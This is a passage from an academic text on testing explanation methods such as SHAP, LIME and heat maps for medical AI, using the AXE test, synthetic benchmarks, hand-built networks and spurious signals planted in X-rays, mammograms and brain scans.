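Rawal and colleagues propose a test that removes no inputs and needs no reference explanation. They begin with three principles for judging importance scores. The best explanation may differ from one patient to the next (*local contextualization*). It should depend on the model and not only on the data (*model relativism*). It should not depend on how the model behaves on artificial inputs unlike any in the data (*on-manifold evaluation*). Removal tests violate the third principle whenever they create a patient who could not exist.

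The AXE test treats an explanation as good if its top-ranked inputs are enough to predict the model's output. For each patient, the tester takes the n inputs with the largest importance scores, ignoring their signs, and finds the k patients in the dataset who are most similar on those inputs alone. The tester then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the patient. The explanation method's score is the share of patients for whom this prediction is right.

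In the paper's medical example, a network classified one person as diabetic, and four methods gave conflicting explanations. With four inputs and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. SHAP's score means the network also predicted diabetes for all five people who resembled the patient on SHAP's top four inputs, compared with two of the five for the gradient. These scores come from a single patient, so they don't rank the methods in general.

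The main experiment used models built to fool LIME or SHAP. The models made decisions by race or gender for real people, but used a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so LIME or SHAP would report the harmless feature as the important one. In ten cases from lending and criminal justice, Rawal and colleagues compared explanations that ranked the protected feature first with ones that ranked a harmless feature first. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten. A score based on altering the important inputs failed to do so in three cases, and one based on altering the unimportant inputs failed in seven. On a credit model designed to fool LIME, AXE gave the correct explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while the score based on altering the important inputs gave them 0.03 and 0.15 respectively.

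AXE also handles the kidney alarm well. Patients with high creatinine all set off the alarm, and so do patients with high urea, so an explanation that ranks either first gets a full score. But for the same reason, AXE can give a high score to an explanation that names an input the model ignores. If a model uses only creatinine, and urea nearly always rises with it, an explanation that names urea will score almost as well as one that names creatinine.

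More generally, AXE uses the model only through its outputs on the dataset. Two models with identical outputs get identical AXE scores for any explanation, even if one uses creatinine and the other urea. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present AXE as a way to tell apart models that predict similarly but work differently, but it can do so only where their predictions differ. AXE also gives explanations little credit for ranking suppressors highly. In the blood-pressure example, age passes every removal test but does not by itself help predict the model's output, so an explanation that ranked age first would score no better than chance with n = 1.

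AXE ignores signs, so an explanation gets the same score whether it shows high lactate as raising or lowering the risk. If a model labels only one patient in ten as high-risk, guessing "low risk" for everyone is right 90% of the time, so even a useless explanation can score about 0.9. Rawal and colleagues allow other measures in place of accuracy, and for rare outcomes a tester would need one, along with the score of a random ranking for comparison. They designed AXE for tabular data and yes-or-no outputs, and it can't directly score a heat map on an X-ray.

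## Artificial patients and images with known answers

Hospital data come without a known correct explanation, but researchers who create artificial data can decide in advance what the correct explanation will be. Baer and colleagues checked removal scores this way by adding a pattern to random noise and recording where they put it. Other groups have built whole benchmarks on the same principle, with artificial tables, images and health records. These groups disagree about what the known answer should be, and the explanation methods that do best change with that choice.

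### From random noise to a score

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a software package that generates artificial time series and scores explanations of them. The package's worked example goes through the usual steps of a fully synthetic benchmark:

1. Choose how the data vary when nothing of interest is present. Here, each record is 100 time points of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.
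2. Choose which inputs fix the label. A 30-point stretch at a random place contains one smooth peak in the first class and a repeating wave in the second. The package stores the position of this stretch for every record.
3. Train a model to tell the classes apart, using 200 records.
4. Run the explanation method on 50 new records.
5. Score each explanation against the stored position.

Placing the stretch at random makes the test harder to pass by accident. If it were always in the same place, an explanation that didn't depend on the model could score well by marking that place every time, as the average mask did on chest X-rays.

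The usual score is the area under the precision-recall curve, but its random baseline differs between datasets. Suppose 10 of 100 points are relevant, which gives a random baseline of 0.10, and an explanation method gets an area of 0.55. Baer and colleagues rescale the area by subtracting the baseline and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it:

(0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.50

The method scored halfway between guessing and perfection. If 40 of the 100 points had been relevant, the same area of 0.55 would have been rescaled to (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25. A negative result means the explanation did worse than guessing.

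### Answers taken from the data

The stored position describes the data, since it records where the experimenter put the information about the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* makes this explicit by counting a pixel as relevant only if it is statistically associated with the label. The study used images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which the label affected a patch in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A separate source of noise affected the upper left and the upper right, so the pixels in the upper right were suppressors.

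Wilming and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets at each of five signal strengths. With no signal, every explanation method did no better than guessing, as it should. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, and so was Pattern at separating relevant from irrelevant pixels. LIME and permutation importance reached an AUC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, and SHAP scored between these two and Pattern. Permutation importance even gave the suppressors in the upper right more importance than the lower left, where the signal was free of the added noise source.

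Pattern had an advantage because it measures how each input varies with the model's output, which is close to the study's definition of a correct answer. The best methods for single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, apply the same idea layer by layer. They produced nearly the same map for an individual image as for the whole dataset, and that map barely resembled the image. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same two corners, but it would be a serious fault when looking for lung nodules, which can appear anywhere.

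Some explanations describe a clinical state rather than single inputs. An infection, for example, affects temperature, heart rate and several blood tests at once. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method called TCAV to explain predictions in terms of concepts like these. The analyst collects records that show the concept and others that don't, then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two groups. If moving the activity in that direction changes the prediction, the concept influences it.

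To check explanations against a known answer, Mincu and colleagues generated 10,000 time series, each with 100 time points and ten inputs. Two hidden concepts each controlled five of the inputs and one label. When a concept switched on, a sine wave appeared in its five inputs and its label changed from 0 to 1. The network's AUC was 0.927, and the explanations matched the known answer. For each label, only the concept that controlled it had a clear influence, which appeared when the concept switched on.

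These series were noise and sine waves that bore little resemblance to a patient's record, and the two concepts never appeared in the same input. Results on real records were less clear. Mincu and colleagues also trained a network on MIMIC-III to predict kidney injury and looked for a direction that separated men from women, but found none that did significantly better than chance. They point out that the network might still have relied on sex, because a poor choice of patients or time window could have hidden the difference. Since the right answer for this network was unknown, nobody could tell whether it made no use of sex or the test had missed it.

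### Answers computed from the trained model

Artificial data can also supply a reference for what the trained model does. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses such data to compute a model's exact Shapley values. This requires knowing how the unknown inputs vary given the known ones. A hospital would have to estimate that from patients who share the known values, and there may be very few. For normally distributed artificial data, a formula gives it exactly. If age and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.5, people whose age is 2 standard deviations above average have blood pressure that averages 1 standard deviation above the overall mean, with a variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 times the overall variance.

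The calculation covers every possible set of known inputs, which means 2,048 sets for 11 inputs and about 268 million for the 28 hourly measurements in the intensive-care model of Tonekaboni and colleagues. Exact values are therefore practical only for tables with few inputs.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, XAI-Bench, compares explanations with these exact values and also runs several removal tests. The table gives results for a neural network trained on inputs with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated inputs. MAPLE combines local, global and example-based explanation. breakDown adds inputs one by one, choosing the one with the largest effect on the output each time.

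| Measure | Random scores | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.127 |
| Correlation with the effect of replacing each input alone | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity: do effects follow the ranking as inputs are added? | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
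| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| Error in predicting the response to noise (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.126 |

BreakDown ranked last on agreement with the exact Shapley values but first on monotonicity. However, monotonicity hardly distinguishes between the methods, and random scores did slightly better on it than LIME. SHAPR's lead in the first row is expected, because Liu and colleagues define the exact values by the observational version of SHAP, which SHAPR estimates. A developer who wanted the interventional version would need different reference values, which the benchmark can also compute.

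Artificial data also let an experimenter change one property at a time. When Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between inputs, the scores for replacing single inputs generally fell. On a simple linear dataset, most methods scored above 0.9 with independent inputs, but LIME lost up to about 90% of its score when the correlation reached 0.99. Some inputs in medical records are nearly as closely correlated, such as systolic and mean blood pressure.

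To make the data more realistic, Liu and colleagues imitated a real table of 11 chemical measurements of wine. They drew artificial wines with the same correlations and gave each a quality rating based on the most similar real wines. A hospital could imitate a table of laboratory values in the same way. The measures still disagreed. For a decision tree trained on these data, SHAPR had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact Shapley values but scored 0.549 on ROAR, well below the 0.698 for random scores.

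Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the correct importance of a part as the change in the trained model's output when that part is missing:

importance = f(x) − f(x without the part)

This framework uses a removal test to produce the reference explanation. Removal is cleaner with an artificial object than in a photograph, because the experimenter can redraw the object without the part. The framework extends an earlier dataset of artificial birds with removable beaks, wings, tails and other parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so incomplete birds are not unusual inputs for the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted the birds to black silhouettes, turned the outlines into time series, and built a table with three inputs. They tested nine explanation methods, though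 not every method on every kind of data.

On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did best on the silhouettes with 0.380, and LIME did worst with 0.293. But LIME was the best of the six methods at separating relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, with an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.510 for integrated gradients. RISE did best on the time series with 0.522. On the tabular data, the gradient scored 0.980, integrated gradients 0.642 and LIME 0.560.

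The gradient scored nearly perfectly because the reference was almost proportional to it. For the table, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered an input by one of 100 small steps instead of removing it. The reference was therefore f(x) − f(x − 0.01), which for a smooth model is about 0.01 times the gradient. In the 8-by-8 images, gradients scored worse than Pattern because they also marked the suppressors, but marking them would have been correct under the definition used for the table.

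Removing one part at a time also causes the same problem as in the kidney alarm. If a network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing only one doesn't change the output, so both get a reference importance of zero.

### When the network ignores the planted signal

A reference taken from the trained model remains valid even if the model is poor. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' time-series classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 0.63, but they could still measure how its output changed. A reference taken from the data may not be valid for a poor model, because it identifies where the information is, and the network may have learned to use something else.

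Most such benchmarks assume, as Baer states, that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if nothing else distinguishes the classes. But the model may use only part of that feature. For example, a network could detect a level shift from its edges alone. In one of Baer and colleagues' tests with a 60-point level shift, occlusion got a rescaled score of −0.18, worse than guessing, but we can't tell from the score alone whether occlusion failed or the network used only the edges.

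The data may also contain a clue that the experimenter did not intend. Suppose each record is 150 points of noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a 60-point sine wave with a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Researchers commonly rescale every record to the same overall spread before training. The taller wave adds more to the spread, so rescaling shrinks the noise around it more, to a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 0.91. The points outside the wave are then enough to classify more than nine in ten records correctly. A network could learn to rely on those points, and a faithful explanation of that network would score badly because it would highlight them instead of the wave.

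In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) placed shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained convolutional networks to recognise the objects. When every object appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95% of the importance on the object. When some objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, that share fell to 53%, while the networks' accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. The figures varied a good deal between training runs, but the share probably fell because the networks had started to use the background. Scoring the importance maps against the object's outline would have counted this fall as an error by integrated gradients, even if the maps correctly showed what the networks used.

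The result was less clear for a vision transformer, another type of network. With balanced backgrounds, integrated gradients assigned only 68% of the importance to the object. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer used distant parts of the image, but their experiment can't rule out that the explanation was wrong.

They also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In a version trained to do this reliably, an explanation method that removes words one at a time identified the trigger perfectly, with a score of 1.00. The same method scored 0.08 on a less reliable version, so the difference came from the model.

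Researchers have tried to limit the problem while still using trained models. Mincu and colleagues identified their concepts using only records on which the network was right at least 80% of the time. This makes it likely that the network had learned something relevant, but doesn't establish what. Wilming and colleagues added a score that measures what share of an explanation's highest-ranked pixels are relevant. An explanation then loses little for omitting a relevant pixel that the classifier may not have needed, but it still loses points for marking an unintended clue that the classifier used.

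### Networks built by hand

Lee and colleagues removed the uncertainty about the model by setting each network's weights by hand instead of training it. Each network carries out one simple behaviour on matching artificial data. The benchmark is named after unit tests, which programmers use to check one small piece of software. One network adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In another, the weight of one input depends on the value of a second. A third has inputs that can conflict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death. A normal temperature would usually lower the predicted risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.

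The table gives the average squared error of three methods, first for the hand-built network and then, for comparison, for ordinary networks trained on the same data.

| Behaviour | Integrated gradients | Shapley values (sampled) | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Interaction | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
| Conflict | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
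| Any one input is enough (OR) | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

Integrated gradients made no error on the hand-built network, so its error of 0.084 on the trained networks probably arose because they had not learned the intended rule exactly. With only the trained networks, someone could conclude that integrated gradients handles interactions imperfectly.

Knowing every weight still leaves more than one way to divide credit among the inputs, as the example of f = min(x₁, x₂) showed. Lee and colleagues derived the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. Shapley values split an interaction's effect among the inputs involved, so their error of 0.073 may reflect a different definition of importance more than a mistake.

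Hand-built networks are less realistic than trained ones. Nobody can write down by hand the weights of a network that finds pneumonia on an X-ray, and the networks that people can write down may behave differently from trained ones. In the conflict test, for example, two conflicting inputs push the gradient inside the hand-built network to zero, so integrated gradients gives neither input any importance. The method's error was almost three times as large on this network as on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues think that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so that some gradient gets through. If so, the hand-built network makes this weakness look more serious than it is in practice.

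### Why an easy failure counts for more than an easy success

An explanation method that finds a wave in random noise can work in at least one simple case. A chest X-ray has far more inputs, the inputs are correlated, several signs may indicate the same disease, and the network is much larger. Success on the artificial data therefore gives little reason to expect success on the X-ray. All the methods Lee and colleagues tried were nearly perfect on the weighted sum, including those that did badly on other tests.

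A failure is more informative to a developer, because if the model's workings are known and the reference matches what the method is meant to measure, the error must come from the method or the software. Lee and colleagues found such an error in Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods. Some inputs in one hand-built classifier added the same amount to every class's score, so they could not affect the predicted probabilities and should have received no importance. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test, while integrated gradients had none. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it removed the error. On trained networks the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-built models would probably have missed the fault.

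Another failure follows from a method's formula. Some explanations multiply each input by its gradient, so any input with a value of zero gets a score of zero. Lee and colleagues point out that a heart rate of zero means the heart has stopped, and a model may rightly base its whole prediction on it. When they tested such inputs on the hand-built networks, this method had an error of 11.9 and integrated gradients had none, though integrated gradients would have the same fault with a baseline of zero. The multiplication causes the fault, so the fault will recur in any network, however realistic the data. The failure on conflicting inputs is weaker evidence because it depends on how the network was built.

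Developers can therefore use simple artificial data to reject a method or find a bug with little effort, but they need more realistic tests before trusting a method that passes. They can add realism by putting artificial lesions into real brain scans, as the next section describes, or by simulating the whole scan in more detail.

### Synthetic mammograms and a proposal from FDA scientists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. Four of its scientists, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose judging an explanation by four criteria, in this order:

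1. Consistency: the explanation stays much the same when the image changes slightly.
2. Plausibility: it agrees with expert annotations or another accepted reference.
3. Fidelity: their word for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness: it helps clinicians do a specific task better or faster.

A developer can run the first three checks on existing data. Only the usefulness check needs a study with clinicians, who then review only the explanations that have passed the other checks if it is done last.

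Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They had trained a network to find lesions with a 7 mm radius in fatty breast tissue. It did so without error, so they used 5 mm lesions to make the test harder. They compared two kinds of heat map. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern shared by the network's feature maps. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and records how much the output changes.

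To test consistency, the researchers varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. Giving real patients extra radiation to test a heat map would be unethical, but a simulation can image the same breast at any dose. The heat maps changed noticeably even though the network's accuracy remained stable. However, some of the rotations were large, including one of 50 degrees, which is much more than a patient's movement would cause.

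Ablation-CAM overlapped the lesions significantly better than Eigen-CAM. It also did better on fidelity, which Lago and colleagues measured by randomizing the network's weights and by covering the part of the image where the map was brightest. The fidelity result is less convincing, because in their example of high fidelity, covering that region changed the heat map a great deal but did not change the prediction. In a removal test, this would count against the map, since the region it marked as most important was not needed for the prediction. Ablation-CAM also computes its scores by switching off parts of the network, so a test that covers part of the image may favour it. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of accuracy after such changes can have several causes.

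Checking plausibility before fidelity is risky if developers discard explanations that fail the first check. The heat maps that highlighted side markers on the COVID-19 films were implausible but faithful, and they exposed a serious fault in the classifier. A developer who discarded them as implausible would never have tested their fidelity. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, of a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image, and say that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. Yet in their sequence, an explanation must pass the first three criteria before clinicians see it.

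The framework sets no pass marks, so developers would have to choose and justify a threshold for each criterion and medical task. Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, so the study provides no evidence that either kind of heat map would help a radiologist find a lesion. The paper also states that it gives its authors' views and is not FDA policy, so a manufacturer would not meet a regulatory requirement just by following the four steps.

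## Real scans with planted signals

A half-synthetic test adds only a planted signal to a patient's real scan, so the network still has to process real anatomy. Lago and colleagues, by contrast, had to simulate a whole breast to know exactly where the lesion was. As with fully artificial data, the experimenter ties the signal to the label, for instance by putting a hospital tag on most of the X-rays that show an enlarged heart. The experimenter then trains a network on the altered scans and compares its explanations with the signal's known position.

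Before that comparison, the experimenter should check that the network's predictions depend on the tag. If they depend on the heart instead, a faithful map will highlight the heart and get a bad score.

### Checking that the network uses the signal

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a clear example of this check, using pictures of cats and dogs rather than medical scans. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, then trained convolutional networks to tell the animals apart. On new pictures with the same split, the networks had an AUC of 0.92. The AUC fell to 0.79 when half of each animal's pictures had the watermark, and to 0.86 when none did. Control networks trained with the watermark on half of each animal's pictures had an AUC of 0.89 in all three tests, so the drops were not due to the test pictures being harder to classify.

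Deleting the watermark lowered the AUC less than scattering it at random, probably because the AUC depends only on how a network ranks the pictures. If the watermark adds a fixed amount to the "dog" score, deleting it everywhere means the ranking depends only on the animal. Putting it on half of the cats ranks some of them above unmarked dogs. A developer who only deletes a signal and checks the AUC can therefore underestimate how much the network relies on it.

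Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance more directly. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the signal's class. The "spurious score" was the fraction that then moved into that class, so 180 of 200 images would give a score of 0.90. They called a network contaminated if it scored above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, checked each film separately and scored an explanation only if adding or removing the signal reversed the network's prediction.

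In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on chest X-rays and retinal scans. They found that the networks' reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it was linked to the diagnosis in the training data.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

A planted signal can also stand in for the disease itself. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, added artificial lesions to MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions resembled white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that are common in ageing brains. Each slice received three to five lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the network had to say which. The researchers sorted the shapes by compactness, which compares a shape's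 area A with that of a circle of the same perimeter p:

compactness = 4πA/p²

A circle scores 1 and a strip ten times as long as it is wide scores 0.26. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled scans to train a large network from scratch, so developers usually start with one that has already learned another task. Oliveira and colleagues compared two versions of the network VGG-16, one that had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet and one that had learned to tell men's brain scans from women's. They then retrained each version on the lesions to five depths, ranging from only the first group of layers to the whole network.

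They tested integrated gradients, gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, LRP, guided backpropagation and the closely related deconvolution. If the lesions in a slice cover n pixels, the score is the share of the n brightest pixels in the method's map that lie inside the lesions. As baselines that involve no learning, they also scored two edge detectors and an untrained network, which classified 50% of slices correctly.

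All the networks except those with the least retraining were more than 90% accurate. The lesions' shape was the only intended difference between the two classes, so the networks could hardly have reached that accuracy without using it. To keep wrong predictions out of the comparison, Oliveira and colleagues scored explanations only on the 2,371 test slices that every network had classified correctly. Three results matter for clinical use:

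- The networks that started from photographs were more accurate, but often had worse maps. With little retraining this was true for every explanation method, and for deconvolution the gap was considerable.
- More accurate networks generally had better maps. Among networks of similar accuracy, those that started from brain scans had better maps than those that started from photographs.
- The scores for single slices ranged from very good to very poor, even for accurate networks. A doctor looking at one patient's map would not know which kind it was.

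Most maps did not highlight every lesion. This may not be an error, because all the lesions in a slice were of the same type, so a network could classify the slice from just one. The study did not remove lesions one at a time to test which ones the classification depended on.

Oliveira and colleagues chose not to use experts' outlines as the reference. Like Haufe and colleagues, they object that experts may reject a correct explanation because it shows a pattern the experts don't yet know. Experts can also outline the wrong features, because earlier studies were small or because they mistook a confounder or a suppressor for a sign of disease, and a correct explanation would then seem to have missed something. Medical opinion also changes, and whether amyloid and tau deposits cause dementia is currently disputed. Oliveira and colleagues still see annotated scans as a useful complement, and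 they concede that their own task has no physiological basis. They based the task on two types of lesion rather than on healthy and diseased brains because they could not define which pixels make a brain healthy.

### Tags, stripes and blur on hand X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would warn users about a fault they did not suspect. They trained networks on 12,282 X-rays of children's hands to recognise five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. For each contaminated network, they added one of three spurious signals to the pre-puberty X-rays only: the letters "MGH", like a hospital's tag; a pair of vertical stripes; or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays graded for arthritis and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

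They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was feature attribution, using gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second was TCAV, the concept method that Mincu and colleagues later adapted for health records. The third ranked the training images by influence, an estimate of how much retraining without an image would change the network's error on the film being explained.

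The table gives SSIM scores for the feature attributions on hand X-rays. The first, second and fourth columns compare a map with the reference explanation, which highlights only the planted signal. The third column compares a contaminated network's maps with a clean network's on films without a tag.

| Method | Tagged film, contaminated network | Tagged film, clean network | Untagged film, contaminated against clean | Blurred film, contaminated network |
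|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first column) and only somewhat less when the network ignored it (second column). In the dog photographs, the gradient maps even matched the tag better for clean networks (0.76) than for contaminated ones (0.71). A user who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it.

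The third column simulates a user who has only untagged films. A high score, as with guided backpropagation, means that the contaminated network's maps look normal and the user gets no warning. The other three methods had low scores, so their maps differed between the two networks. But the repeatability tests on chest X-rays showed that maps can differ just as much between two sound networks, and a hospital that has bought one network has no clean copy to compare it with.

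All four methods did badly on the blur. The size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix, with differently labelled measures, gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand films.

TCAV had fewer false alarms. It correctly indicated that clean networks did not rely on the planted signals, and it detected the tag and the stripes in contaminated networks, though not the blur. But TCAV only tests concepts that the user supplies. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between contaminated and clean networks. They also tried a version that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

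The influence rankings had a similar limitation. For a tagged film, a contaminated network's most influential training images included more tagged films, but users would see this only if they thought to check a tagged film. A common quality check, which measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the film being examined, could also mislead users because contaminated networks did better on it than clean ones.

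### Can people or programs see an unknown signal?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal.

Uninformed participants gave the contaminated classifier a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence rankings, and 4 with no explanation. Among informed participants, the median was 2 with TCAV, 3 with SmoothGrad or influence rankings, and 4 with no explanation. Only the informed TCAV group rejected the classifier. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV did rate the clean classifier one point higher, at 4, so the explanations helped somewhat, but a median of 3 is probably too high to stop people from using a faulty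 model.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. It used a classifier trained on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. The maps showed that the classifier relied on the backgrounds, but users did not convincingly reject it.

These results leave open whether the explanations contain no trace of an unknown signal or people fail to notice it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a second network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 contaminated and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes. The second network learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged from a single explanation whether each of the remaining 60 networks was contaminated. The score is the second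 network's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. Each table cell gives the score for flat shapes, then the score for three-dimensional ones.

| Planted signal | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

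The second network could often recognise contamination even from pictures that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the signal's class. For integrated gradients, the network's accuracy on such pictures was 59% to 69% with flat shapes and at least 98% with three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps of the three-dimensional shapes that would have alerted a person.

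They also criticised the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. When they replaced an ideal heat map with pure noise, its similarity to the reference, measured by SSIM, fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. But SSIM scores depend on how the experimenter scales the maps, and two random images scored below 0.00023 in Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, so the criticism may not fully apply to the hand X-rays. Accuracy is still easier to interpret than SSIM when the rate expected from guessing is known.

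A hospital couldn't use Cardozo and colleagues' result to find an unknown signal, because the second network was trained on networks contaminated with the signal it had to detect. A developer who could prepare such a training set would already know what to look for. The result does show that a signal may be missed because of the reader as much as the explanation. However, the pictures contained a single simple shape, and nobody has shown that the same traces would be readable in maps of a chest X-ray.

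### Enlarged hearts and a wider choice of methods

Sun and colleagues tested other explanation methods on networks that detected an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. The planted signal was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, or a slanted block that hid the bottom of the image. It appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and on none of the others. The test X-rays had the same proportions, so the worst networks would have scored highest in ordinary testing, with an AUC that rose with the contamination and came close to 1 when every positive X-ray carried the signal.

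The main score, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the signal's pixels that are in the top 10% of the map. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't penalize highlights elsewhere, because a network can use the heart as well as the tag. A second score compares the maps of the same film with and without the signal. It includes only films whose prediction reverses, so the maps should differ too. With 100% contamination, some comparisons had no results because no film's prediction reversed.

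SHAP did best among the methods that can explain any trained network. It was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its scoring of whole patches of the image, since one patch can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net, a network that makes its predictions from its own importance maps, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the lines clearly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the signal, which is consistent with its false alarms on the hand X-rays.

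Sun and colleagues concluded that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, but they tested neither method, and the two studies differ mainly in what they expect of the user. Sun and colleagues used a computer to score maps for films that contained the signal, with its position known, and did not test whether a person would notice an unexpected signal. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps highlighted a tag under those conditions.

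A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), reports that the network's overall explanation for an enlarged heart captured 74.7% of a planted tag's pixels. The figure fell to 0.2% after guidance during training discouraged the network from using the tag. To confirm such a repair, a developer would still need to run the network on films with and without the tag.

### Bright marks on a dark background

False alarms matter because planted spurious signals are usually conspicuous. Clark and colleagues used their watermarked pictures to measure how much an importance map depends on what the network has learned and how much on the picture's appearance. They tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP, dividing the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture.

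The ratio was about 1 for pictures without the watermark and about 2 for the same pictures with it, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained only 2% to 3%.

The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks. This may be correct, because unfamiliar watermarks did affect those networks, lowering their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of each animal's pictures had one. Stronger evidence of error comes from the control networks, which were trained with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs. The watermark barely changed their AUC, yet their maps highlighted it almost as much as the maps of networks that relied on it. Some of this could be the suppressor effect, since a network may need to process the watermark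 to correct for it.

Reversing the colour scale, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, hardly changed the pictures' content or the networks' accuracy. But GradientSHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less importance than the same area without a watermark, so both methods were responding partly to the numbers that encode brightness. Hospital tags are usually white letters on black film, so a test that plants only white tags could make a method look better than it is. Training networks on films with the same tag planted equally often in every class, then scoring their maps, would reveal the problem.

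### Testing the network without an explanation

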